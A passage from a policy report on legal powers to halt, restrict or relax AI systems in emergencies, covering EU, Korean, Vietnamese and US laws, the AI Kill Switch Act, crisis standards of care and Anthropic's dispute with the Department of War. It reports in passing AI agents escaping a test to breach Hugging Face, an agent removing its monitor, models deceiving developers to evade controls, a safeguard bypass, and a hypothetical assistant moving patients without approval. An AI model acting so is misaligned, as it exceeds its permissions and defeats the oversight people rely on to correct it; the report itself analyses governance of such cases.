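| 93 | The European Commission | Have the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing |

Suppose the hospital network were in Europe, its assistant counted as high-risk, and the assistant began moving patients without approval. The bed manager could press the stop button at once, and the network would have to suspend the assistant and report the problem. The national authority could then order the developer to act, but could not press the button itself. The developer might have up to three weeks to comply, and nobody would have to confirm that the assistant had stopped. Perez points out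 that the Act sets the order in which the parties must be told, but not the order in which they must act.

The Act can also give a company a duty it lacks the means to fulfil. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, becomes its legal provider and takes on the duty to correct it. The company that trained the model may still run and control it, but owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help, mostly for proving that the system meets the Act's requirements.

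South Korea's government has a more direct power. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown if that is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. The trigger does not depend on the company's judgement, which is an advantage over the European deployer's duty. But the law names no lead agency, so two ministries could send conflicting requests, or each could wait for the other. The law also lets the science minister recommend but not require that companies build a shutdown function, and a request achieves little if the company has not built one.

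Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national law. Article 12, which took effect in March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without first waiting for the company to fail, which gives officials broad discretion.

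### American states receive reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents. Both laws define these to include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

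The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But neither law lets the recipient interrupt the model or specifies what the recipient should do with the report. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

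An emergency office could still act on a report, for example by warning hospitals to prepare their manual systems. But to stop the model, it would have to persuade the developer or find authority in another law. The federal executive order doesn't fill this gap. It gives AI security tasks to the Homeland Security, War and Treasury departments and two White House offices, but puts none of them in charge. The Commerce Department, which ordered the halt of Fable 5, is not among them.

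### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would for the first time give an American public authority the power to halt an AI system in operation. The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and has not become law. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act.

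The Secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
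- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Applying this trigger to recent cases shows how uneven it is:

| Case | Would the trigger apply? |
|---|---|
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Probably not. Researchers got around a safeguard, but the model pursued no goal of its own and did no known damage. |
| OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face | Arguably. They had broken out of an internal test, and the bill exempts structured testing. |
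| An OpenAI agent removing a monitor | Probably, because it weakened oversight without permission, though OpenAI could dispute that it pursued an unintended goal. |
| The hospital assistant moving patients without approval | Probably, if the model behind it is large enough. |

The bill's trigger is too narrow to cover the worry in June, which was about what people might do with the model. It is also broad, because almost any agent that misunderstands its task could be said to pursue an unintended goal. The Secretary must find that an incident has already occurred, so the Secretary could not use this power to prevent a first one. The only limit on the order itself is that it must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

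The available measures are better designed. The Secretary could order a company to suspend one pattern of use, which would have suited the June case far better than a ban on foreigners. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and warn users where practicable. It would also have to confirm that it had obeyed, which the European rules do not require, and the Secretary would have to check. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

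The provisions for review are weaker. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. In a case like the one in June, access might be restored before any judge had considered the order.

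The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending it. Under the bill, only the company that receives the order may petition, so a hospital that lost its bed planner would have to rely on some other law. The bill lists the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup as considerations for writing the general rules, but does not repeat them for an emergency order.

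### Other bills in Congress

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had several AI bills in September but no timetable for a vote on any of them. By early December, three proposals with more detail had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

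Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release does not disrupt existing users, but it is less helpful in a sudden emergency involving a model that passed its review months ago. The regulator might also hesitate to halt a model it had approved, since that would mean admitting a mistake.

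The SAFE AI Act, from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators might matter most in an emergency, because they could see an alarm without waiting for the company to report it. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before the summer of 2028.

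The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### Whether officials should have this power

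Supporters of this power argue that companies cannot judge their own emergencies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that tech companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety, and asked for binding government standards and independent evaluations. They did not specifically ask for a shutdown power, but ARI has also endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reports that Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

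OpenAI's conduct partly supports the case for giving government this power, since its staff dismissed warning signs in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. But a federal official would not have known about those signs. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the Secretary might have learned of the breach long after it was over. The OpenAI incidents include no clear case of the company recognising a danger to others and refusing to stop, which is the problem an order would remedy. Mostly, the company failed to notice or understand a problem, and that calls for evaluators, logs and faster reports.

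A power to order a halt could still be valuable as a backstop. A company may refuse to halt next time, especially if halting would cost it a great deal and the harm would fall on others. An order also protects a cautious executive, who can tell customers and shareholders that the company had no choice. Perez's study of AI incidents found that public authorities already stop AI systems fairly often under other laws.

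Opponents worry that officials could misuse a power made for AI. Klaassen and Frazier's complaint about unclear triggers applies to the loss-of-control clause in the AI Kill Switch Act. In any given week, an official could probably find an agent somewhere that had pursued an unintended goal, then use that minor fault as grounds for action against a company the administration disliked. Proportionality would be the main defence, but a court might take weeks to apply it.

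In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. A poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite found that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and that half think development should pause. Senator Bernie Sanders has already declared an AI emergency. He had no legal power to do so, and the declaration activated no emergency powers, but an official who did have that power would face the same political pressure.

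The government is sometimes right to act early, and disaster law allows it to do so before a hurricane. In that case the state asks for the help, whereas an early order against an AI company takes something away from people who did not ask for the order. Such an order should therefore respond to a specific threat and impose only a narrow restriction, and on the public evidence the June directive did neither.

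### Perez's emergency power

Perez proposes a power that would meet some of these objections. An agency responsible for AI oversight could order specified activity by AI agents to be interrupted when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order could go to companies that rent out computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that operate the technology. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users, and specify the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that they are met.

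| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | The agency responsible for oversight |
| Trigger | A reported bypass, with no details in the letter | An incident that has already occurred | Serious, imminent harm |
| Scope | All use of two models by foreign nationals | Any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown | Specified activity by AI agents |
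| Duration | 18 days, until the government lifted it | No limit | A short period, renewable if still necessary |
| Review | Negotiation with the government | Reconsideration within days, then a federal court | Prompt review for everyone affected |

Under these rules, Commerce would have had to explain what it feared in the June case, and Anthropic could have started on the right repair that evening. If an order could last only a week, the department would have had to justify it again on 19 and 26 June, and a reviewer could have weighed Anthropic's comparison with other models. The department might also have failed to show imminent harm at first. Critics of the directive would consider that a success, but it would have been a serious drawback if the bypass had turned out to be broad.

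It is harder for an agency to state its reasons when the evidence is secret, or when publishing it would show attackers the method. The agency could give the full reasons to the company and the reviewer immediately and publish a version later. A company also needs to know that an order is genuine. Perez wants the recipient to verify who sent it and whether that person has authority over the particular measure. Without these checks, someone could use a forged letter with a 90-minute deadline to take a rival's product or a hospital's assistant offline.

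The proposal leaves the agency to decide what counts as serious and imminent, which is the hardest judgement. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that could help with bypassed safeguards. It scores how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first test because other models could do the same work. An agency could use such a scale as a trigger, but it would need its own testers to produce the scores, since the companies writing the scale also sell the models.

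Perez would therefore give officials better evidence as well as more power. Deployers would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to tell the provider first. If a deployer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Before deployment, all the companies needed to carry out a halt would agree on a binding plan for it. A hospital could use that plan to establish how much warning it would get and which functions would have to stay on while its staff switched to a manual system.

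## Relaxing limits in an emergency

The emergency powers that Perez and several members of Congress want would all restrict AI systems, but after an earthquake the hospital network mostly needs its assistant to do more. A needless relaxation is harder to notice and reverse than a needless halt. Staff complain at once about a halt, but patients may never learn that a stranger read their records. Medicine has rules for deliberately lowering its standards, and American states tested them during COVID-19.

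### Crisis standards of care

In 2009, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, published guidance for hospitals with more patients than they can treat normally. The approach that developed from it has three levels. In conventional care, a hospital uses its usual space, staff and supplies. In contingency care, it improvises, perhaps by turning a recovery room into an intensive care ward, but patients still get care about as good as usual. In crisis care, the hospital can no longer maintain that quality, and some patients get less than they need so that more people survive. The rules for this last level are called crisis standards of care.

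A hospital can usually move to contingency care by itself. ASPR's *Medical Surge Capacity and Capabilities (MSCC) Handbook* advises planners to set out beforehand how to get the most from existing resources before anyone lowers the standard of care. Under the Institute's guidance, moving to crisis care requires a formal state declaration, usually from the governor or the health department. The declaration can protect doctors who follow the plan from lawsuits. It is also meant to make neighbouring hospitals ration care in the same way, so that a patient's chances do not depend on which hospital treats them.

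The evidence for a declaration should come from indicators and triggers that the state has chosen in advance. An indicator, such as the share of intensive care beds in use, warns of a shortage. A trigger is the point at which officials must act. Before a declaration, hospitals should also have tried to borrow equipment and transfer patients. Many states had not settled these matters when the pandemic began. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) found 31 state plans, of which only 16 had clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility. Eighteen dealt only with pandemic influenza, so they would have been a poor guide in other emergencies, such as an earthquake.

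Idaho declared crisis standards for its northern hospitals in September 2021 and extended them to the whole state ten days later, after a large hospital group asked it to. The declaration let hospitals ration care but did not require it, and each hospital decided how far to go. New York never activated its guidelines for allocating ventilators in the spring of 2020, although state officials let hospitals connect two patients to one ventilator. California made no statewide declaration in the winter of 2020–21, when Los Angeles County told ambulance crews not to bring in adults whose hearts they could not restart at the scene.

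Standards therefore fell with or without a declaration. Without one, county officials and individual hospitals made more of the decisions, and the public had more trouble finding out who was responsible. These cases cannot show whether a declaration saves lives, because states tended to make one when their hospitals were already struggling most.

A state's crisis plan may also be flawed. According to *No protocol and no liability*, federal civil rights officials reviewed Alabama's 2010 guidelines over allegations that they discriminated against people with intellectual disabilities and used strict age cut-offs. Chrisco, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *540 Burn-Specific Triage Guidelines in State-Based Crisis Standards of Care*, warn that state plans may overlook burn patients, whose care takes unusually large amounts of staff time and supplies. Doctors who apply a flawed rule may notice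 and object, but an AI assistant could apply it to every patient in six hospitals before anyone had read the first result. People who represent patients therefore need to examine the rule before an emergency.

### Emergency use authorisation

Crisis standards change how hospitals treat patients, while emergency use authorisation lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow the use of a drug, vaccine or medical device that it has not approved. Before the FDA can authorise a product this way, the health secretary must declare that circumstances justify such authorisations, based on a finding of an actual or potential emergency, or a serious threat. The FDA then judges each product separately.

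One emergency can involve several declarations, each granting a different power. *Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations* lists a public health emergency from 31 January 2020 and two presidential declarations on 13 March. None of these allowed the FDA to authorise an unapproved drug, so the health secretary issued a separate declaration for that on 27 March. Likewise, a finding that an earthquake has overwhelmed the hospital network should not by itself give access to any patient's records.

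For ordinary approval, a drug maker needs "substantial evidence" that its product works, normally from controlled trials. For an emergency authorisation, the FDA must find that:

- the product is for a serious or life-threatening condition;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

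Patients should generally also learn that the product is unapproved and that they may refuse it.

The FDA can authorise a product in an emergency if it "may be effective", which is a low standard. On 28 March 2020 the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19, on weak evidence. It revoked the authorisation eleven weeks later, after a large trial found no benefit and doctors had reported heart problems. For vaccines, which would go to millions of healthy people, the FDA asked for large trials and a median of at least two months' follow-up. The maker has no right to keep an authorisation, and the FDA can revise or revoke it when the product no longer meets the criteria or when public health or safety requires it.

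The FDA has already used this power for AI. In March 2021 it authorised an armband from Tiger Tech that used machine learning to look for signs of possible COVID-19 infection in people without symptoms. The armband supplemented temperature checks and was not a diagnostic test.

A hospital network could use similar tests before it loosened an assistant's limits. The test about alternatives would probably be the most useful. If five bed managers from a neighbouring network could help by telephone, the assistant might not need permission to reserve beds by itself. But patients can refuse a drug far more easily than they can refuse a bed-planning system, so consent protects them less here. The people who approve the change therefore have to give more weight to the risks.

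### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it into service. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority permit a specific system in its own country while that assessment is still under way. The authority may do this only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. It needs a justified request, and the permission must be for a limited period, although the Act sets no maximum length.

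The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on human oversight and record-keeping. Article 46 therefore relaxes the procedure without lowering those requirements, whereas the FDA accepts weaker evidence that a product works. However, an authority in a hurry may struggle to determine that a system complies without the assessment it is allowing the company to postpone.

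The authority has to inform the European Commission and the other member states, and the permission counts as justified unless one of them objects within 15 days. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned and then decides whether the permission is justified. The authority must withdraw the permission if the Commission finds it unjustified.

Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route. When there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, for example, they can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If their request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. This works reasonably well for a list of suspects that nobody has acted on, but discarding results can't undo actions already taken, such as sending an ambulance to another city.

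Article 46 would be of limited help to a European hospital network. If its assistant counted as a medical device, the emergency exception in the law on medical devices would apply instead. The article also covers systems awaiting assessment, whereas the network wants to loosen the limits on one already in service. Changing such a system can require a new assessment if the provider did not plan for the change in the original one. A developer could therefore design a crisis mode in advance and have it assessed with the rest of the system, so that the hospital would not have to wait for an assessment on the night of the earthquake.

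### Mythos for selected defenders

Anthropic relaxed safeguards for particular users in 2026 without any comparable legal procedure. In April it announced Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme that gave organisations an early version of its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. About 50 organisations took part at first, according to Perez. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by June, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia.

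In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to those who already had the early version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says the company worked with the American government on the release. Johnson of CyberScoop reports that Anthropic planned to give others access later, including federal agencies, through a more systematic programme.

At first, Anthropic chose the recipients. After the June directive cut off access, the Commerce Department also had to agree. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved access for "certain trusted partners". After the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating over the remaining Glasswing members, including its foreign partners.

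Choosing who will get relaxed limits before an attack saves time, as Hugging Face learned in July when commercial models refused to analyse its evidence. Starting with companies whose software runs on billions of devices also makes sense, because one repair protects many people. But a small hospital or water utility faces the same attackers with fewer staff, and organisations that aren't invited can't appeal because they have received no decision.

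Admitting everyone, however, would increase the risk that a recipient loses control of its access. If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 22% with 50 recipients and 63% with 200. Engadget mentions reports that officials feared a China-linked group had already got hold of Mythos 5. A sensible compromise would be to publish the criteria, let anyone apply, and give smaller organisations the results of the model's work, such as a list of flaws to repair, without access to the model.

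### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the Mythos case, the developer wanted to relax its safeguards and the government restrained it. Earlier that year, the positions were reversed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Department of War allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

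In the autumn of 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible.

The Pentagon and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of what Anthropic offered to do in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told Pirate Wires that he had asked about a missile attack that left 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic answered that this might be an exception but that he should call each time he needed one. Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti (2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*) that every draft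 contract the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

Nobody can negotiate an exception in 90 seconds, so the contract has to include it beforehand. The Pentagon objected that no list of exceptions could ever be complete. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. That is a fair objection to any scheme of advance consent, including one for a hospital. A list can cover foreseeable needs, but someone also needs the authority to decide unforeseen cases.

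On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March, the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that allow it to exclude suppliers that endanger its systems.

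On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had probably punished Anthropic unlawfully for criticising it in the press. The Department had also given Anthropic no chance to respond and had not considered less intrusive measures, though the law required it to. Lin stressed that the Department could still stop using Claude and find another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

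The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

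The courts emphasised different facts about who controls the model. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it ran on the Department's systems, and that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use an old version for ever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points can be true, since Anthropic could not have stopped Claude during a single night's operation but could change what the Department could do with it over several years.

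On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. For now, one designation is void but the other stands, so the Department can continue to exclude Claude.

### Whether a developer may refuse

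The Department's case rests on accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may decline the government's business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. An emergency strengthens this argument, because the military cannot replace a supplier during an attack. The supplier may also know nothing about the intelligence behind an order.

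Anthropic can answer that a model may be unreliable even when an elected government is using it. A developer has usually seen its model fail in ways that the buyer has not. Requiring that use be lawful is also a weak limit if the law was written before the technology existed. A government that could always compel a developer to remove a safeguard would have a reason to declare emergencies. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors.

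The two restrictions raise different questions. Whether Claude can select targets reliably is partly a factual question. The Department already tests each model before using it, so an independent reviewer could compare the Department's results with Anthropic's. How far a government may watch its own citizens is a political question that neither a company nor a defence department should settle. Lawfare, a legal publication that Albergotti cites, argued that Congress should set these rules.

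Until Congress does, a developer should be free to refuse a use in advance and in writing, so that the buyer knows what it is getting and can go elsewhere. The developer should not be able to add refusals during an operation. If it discovers a fault during one, it should tell the commander immediately, because the commander may be relying on a system that is about to fail.

This works only if the government can turn to another developer. In 2026 it could, because other leading companies had accepted the Department's terms for unclassified work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). If every capable developer refused the same use, the government would have a much better argument for compelling them, although experts disagree about whether the Defense Production Act would allow it.

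### Whether the person who tightens should also loosen

Whoever can loosen a limit should also be able to restore it, just as the FDA can both grant and revoke an emergency authorisation. They know what has changed and should not need permission to correct a mistake. But the authority to tighten a limit does not imply the authority to loosen it. A night engineer needs only a reasonable suspicion to halt an assistant. To loosen its limits, the engineer would also have to know who might be harmed, what the law allows and whether there is a safer alternative.

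People who have loosened a limit may also be slow to admit they were wrong, so others need the power to restore it. In the hydroxychloroquine case, researchers in Britain ran a trial that produced much of the decisive evidence. A hospital could similarly let any ward doctor suspend an emergency permission on that ward, even if only the incident commander can grant it.

The people who may loosen a limit can be out of reach when the telephones fail. The faster route in Article 46 could be a model for changes that staff can easily undo. One person on site could activate a permission from a list agreed in advance, and it would lapse after an hour unless a second person confirmed it. At 200 tasks an hour, an unjustified permission would then affect at most 200 tasks, compared with 2,400 over a 12-hour declaration. Opening records to outsiders cannot be undone, so a second person should approve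 it first.

### The hospital assistant after the earthquake

Most of what the hospital network wants from its assistant falls under contingency care, in which patients should still get roughly the usual treatment. The network can decide on these changes itself if the other organisations with some control over the system have agreed, and it needs the state's declaration only for rationing.

| Limit | Possible relaxation | Who approves it | Condition |
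|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Temporary log-ins for volunteer nurses and ambulance crews | Incident commander | Staff have checked each person's identity and qualifications |
| Bed reservations | The assistant reserves beds directly | Incident commander, on terms agreed earlier with the developer and the bed register | Staff can cancel any reservation |
| Transfers | One doctor approves, without the bed manager | Chief medical officer or deputy | The doctor has not requested the bed |
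| Privacy filter | Emergency clinicians see allergies and medication | Privacy officer; the developer makes the change | Other notes stay closed, and the log records every view |
| Drug orders | Drafting resumes before the stock database is fully repaired | Chief pharmacist | A pharmacist has counted the stock by hand |
| Rationing | The assistant sorts patients by the state's criteria | The state, then the hospital's triage doctors | A doctor decides each case |

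The privacy change is smaller than it looks, because American law already lets hospitals share records for treatment and the network would only be relaxing its own rule. How much each user can see matters more than the number of users. A thief who steals a log-in limited to the medication of 40 patients on one ward can do much less damage than one who can read the full records of 3,000.

Some limits should stay in place throughout an emergency. The network should never switch off the assistant's logs and alerts, the means of halting it, or the identity checks on people who give it orders, and it should never let the assistant loosen its own limits. Staff need these protections to find and reverse mistakes made after other limits are relaxed, and removing them would seldom help a patient sooner. A doctor should always make the final decision to withhold treatment, and the law against discrimination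 still applies during a disaster.

Even these rules have to allow for broken equipment. If the earthquake destroys the log server, a strict logging rule would shut down the bed planner when the hospitals need it most. Instead, staff could record each transfer on paper while the planner went back to proposing transfers for a doctor to approve. If the licensing database is offline, a senior nurse who has worked with a volunteer could vouch for them, and the volunteer could get a read-only log-in for a single ward.

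## Ending crisis operation

The hospital network has to end crisis operation eventually, and the risk of ending it too early depends on what the network changed. If it gave the assistant extra permissions, withdrawing them tightens the assistant's limits, and doing so too early slows patient care somewhat. Restarting an assistant that was halted loosens its limits and can bring the original harm back if done too early.

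Emergency authority can end on a fixed date, when certain conditions are found to hold, or when a body other than the holder terminates it. American emergency law relies mainly on dates and on termination by Congress. Aviation authorities rely on conditions to end the grounding of an aircraft.

### Expiry under the National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending a national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found that four emergencies were in force, including one from a postal strike in 1970. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from remaining in force after their causes had ended.

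The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints the National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days. The president can end it sooner by proclamation, and Congress can end it by joint resolution. Every six months, each house must also "meet to consider a vote" on ending it.

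Renewal has proved easy. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended the emergency into its 48th year for two reasons that a president could repeat indefinitely: relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still implementing their 1981 agreements.

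The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number of emergencies now in force at 48, up from the 34 that the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported for October 2019. Other tallies differ by a few, partly because some orders modify an older emergency while others declare a new one. All but three of the 34 rested on a law that presidents use to impose economic sanctions, so most were foreign policy programmes that Congress may have been content to leave alone, which makes the total less alarming. But it also means that "emergency" has become a routine legal basis for policies that last for decades.

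An expiry date works when the holder no longer needs the power. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists a 2009 declaration about H1N1 influenza that no president appears to have renewed or terminated, so under the Act it would have lapsed after a year. An expiry date is less effective when the holder wants to keep the power. According to the Brennan Center, a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late. The president then renewed it.

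The hospital network's 12-hour limit on extra permissions could fail in the same way if the same official judged the evidence at every renewal, even if that evidence was new each time. After the second renewal, someone else should also have to sign.

### Termination by another body

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but no presidential signature. The Supreme Court removed that option in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives overturned that decision by a vote of its own, as the immigration law allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that the Court considered the vote a legislative act because it changed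 a person's legal rights. Legislative acts have to pass both houses and go to the president. Two weeks later, the Court applied the same rule to vetoes by both houses together.

Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 so that it needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto that resolution. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds majority in each house. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls this barrier effectively insurmountable. By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only the one on COVID-19 had become law, in April 2023. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override the veto.

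Public records show few of the required six-month reviews. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two in 1980, both on Iran, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another until 2005 or 2006. Congress has treated the requirement as an option to vote, which members seldom use.

Courts can remove a power without ending the emergency behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that the House voted 219–211 in February 2026 to end the emergency that Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada. The Senate had passed a similar resolution in April 2025, and the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) expected a veto. Later in February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the law behind Trump's emergency tariffs did not authorise them. In June, the Brennan Center for Justice still listed no termination for the Canadian emergency. Diamond explains that judges readily examine whether a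 statute grants a particular power but often decline to decide whether an emergency exists.

After COVID-19, some states changed their laws so that an emergency ends unless the legislature extends it. In 2020, Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end Governor Tom Wolf's pandemic emergency, but the state's supreme court held, much as in *Chadha*, that he could veto the resolution. Voters amended the state constitution in May 2021. A disaster declaration now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's signature. The legislature ended the pandemic emergency that June. In August, a declaration about opioid overdoses, in force since 2018, lapsed because the legislature had not extended it.

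A 2021 Kentucky law ends many of a governor's emergency orders after 30 days unless the legislature agrees to extend them. The legislature was not in session when the law took effect that August, so Governor Andy Beshear had to call it back during a surge of infections. In three days, legislators extended the state of emergency and ended a mask requirement in schools.

These cases show that a consent rule transfers real control, but they don't show whether people fared better. Most of the new limits took effect after the worst of the pandemic, and the states that adopted them already differed politically from those that did not, so comparing death rates would reveal little about the rule's effect. A short limit may also do no harm in a short emergency. After part of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, Pennsylvania reopened the road in 12 days, well within the 21-day limit.

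The default when nobody acts matters more than the number of days. A national emergency continues if Congress does nothing, whereas a Pennsylvania emergency ends if the state legislature does nothing. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would bring federal law closer to Pennsylvania's by ending an emergency unless Congress enacted a law approving its renewal. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to begin limiting these powers.

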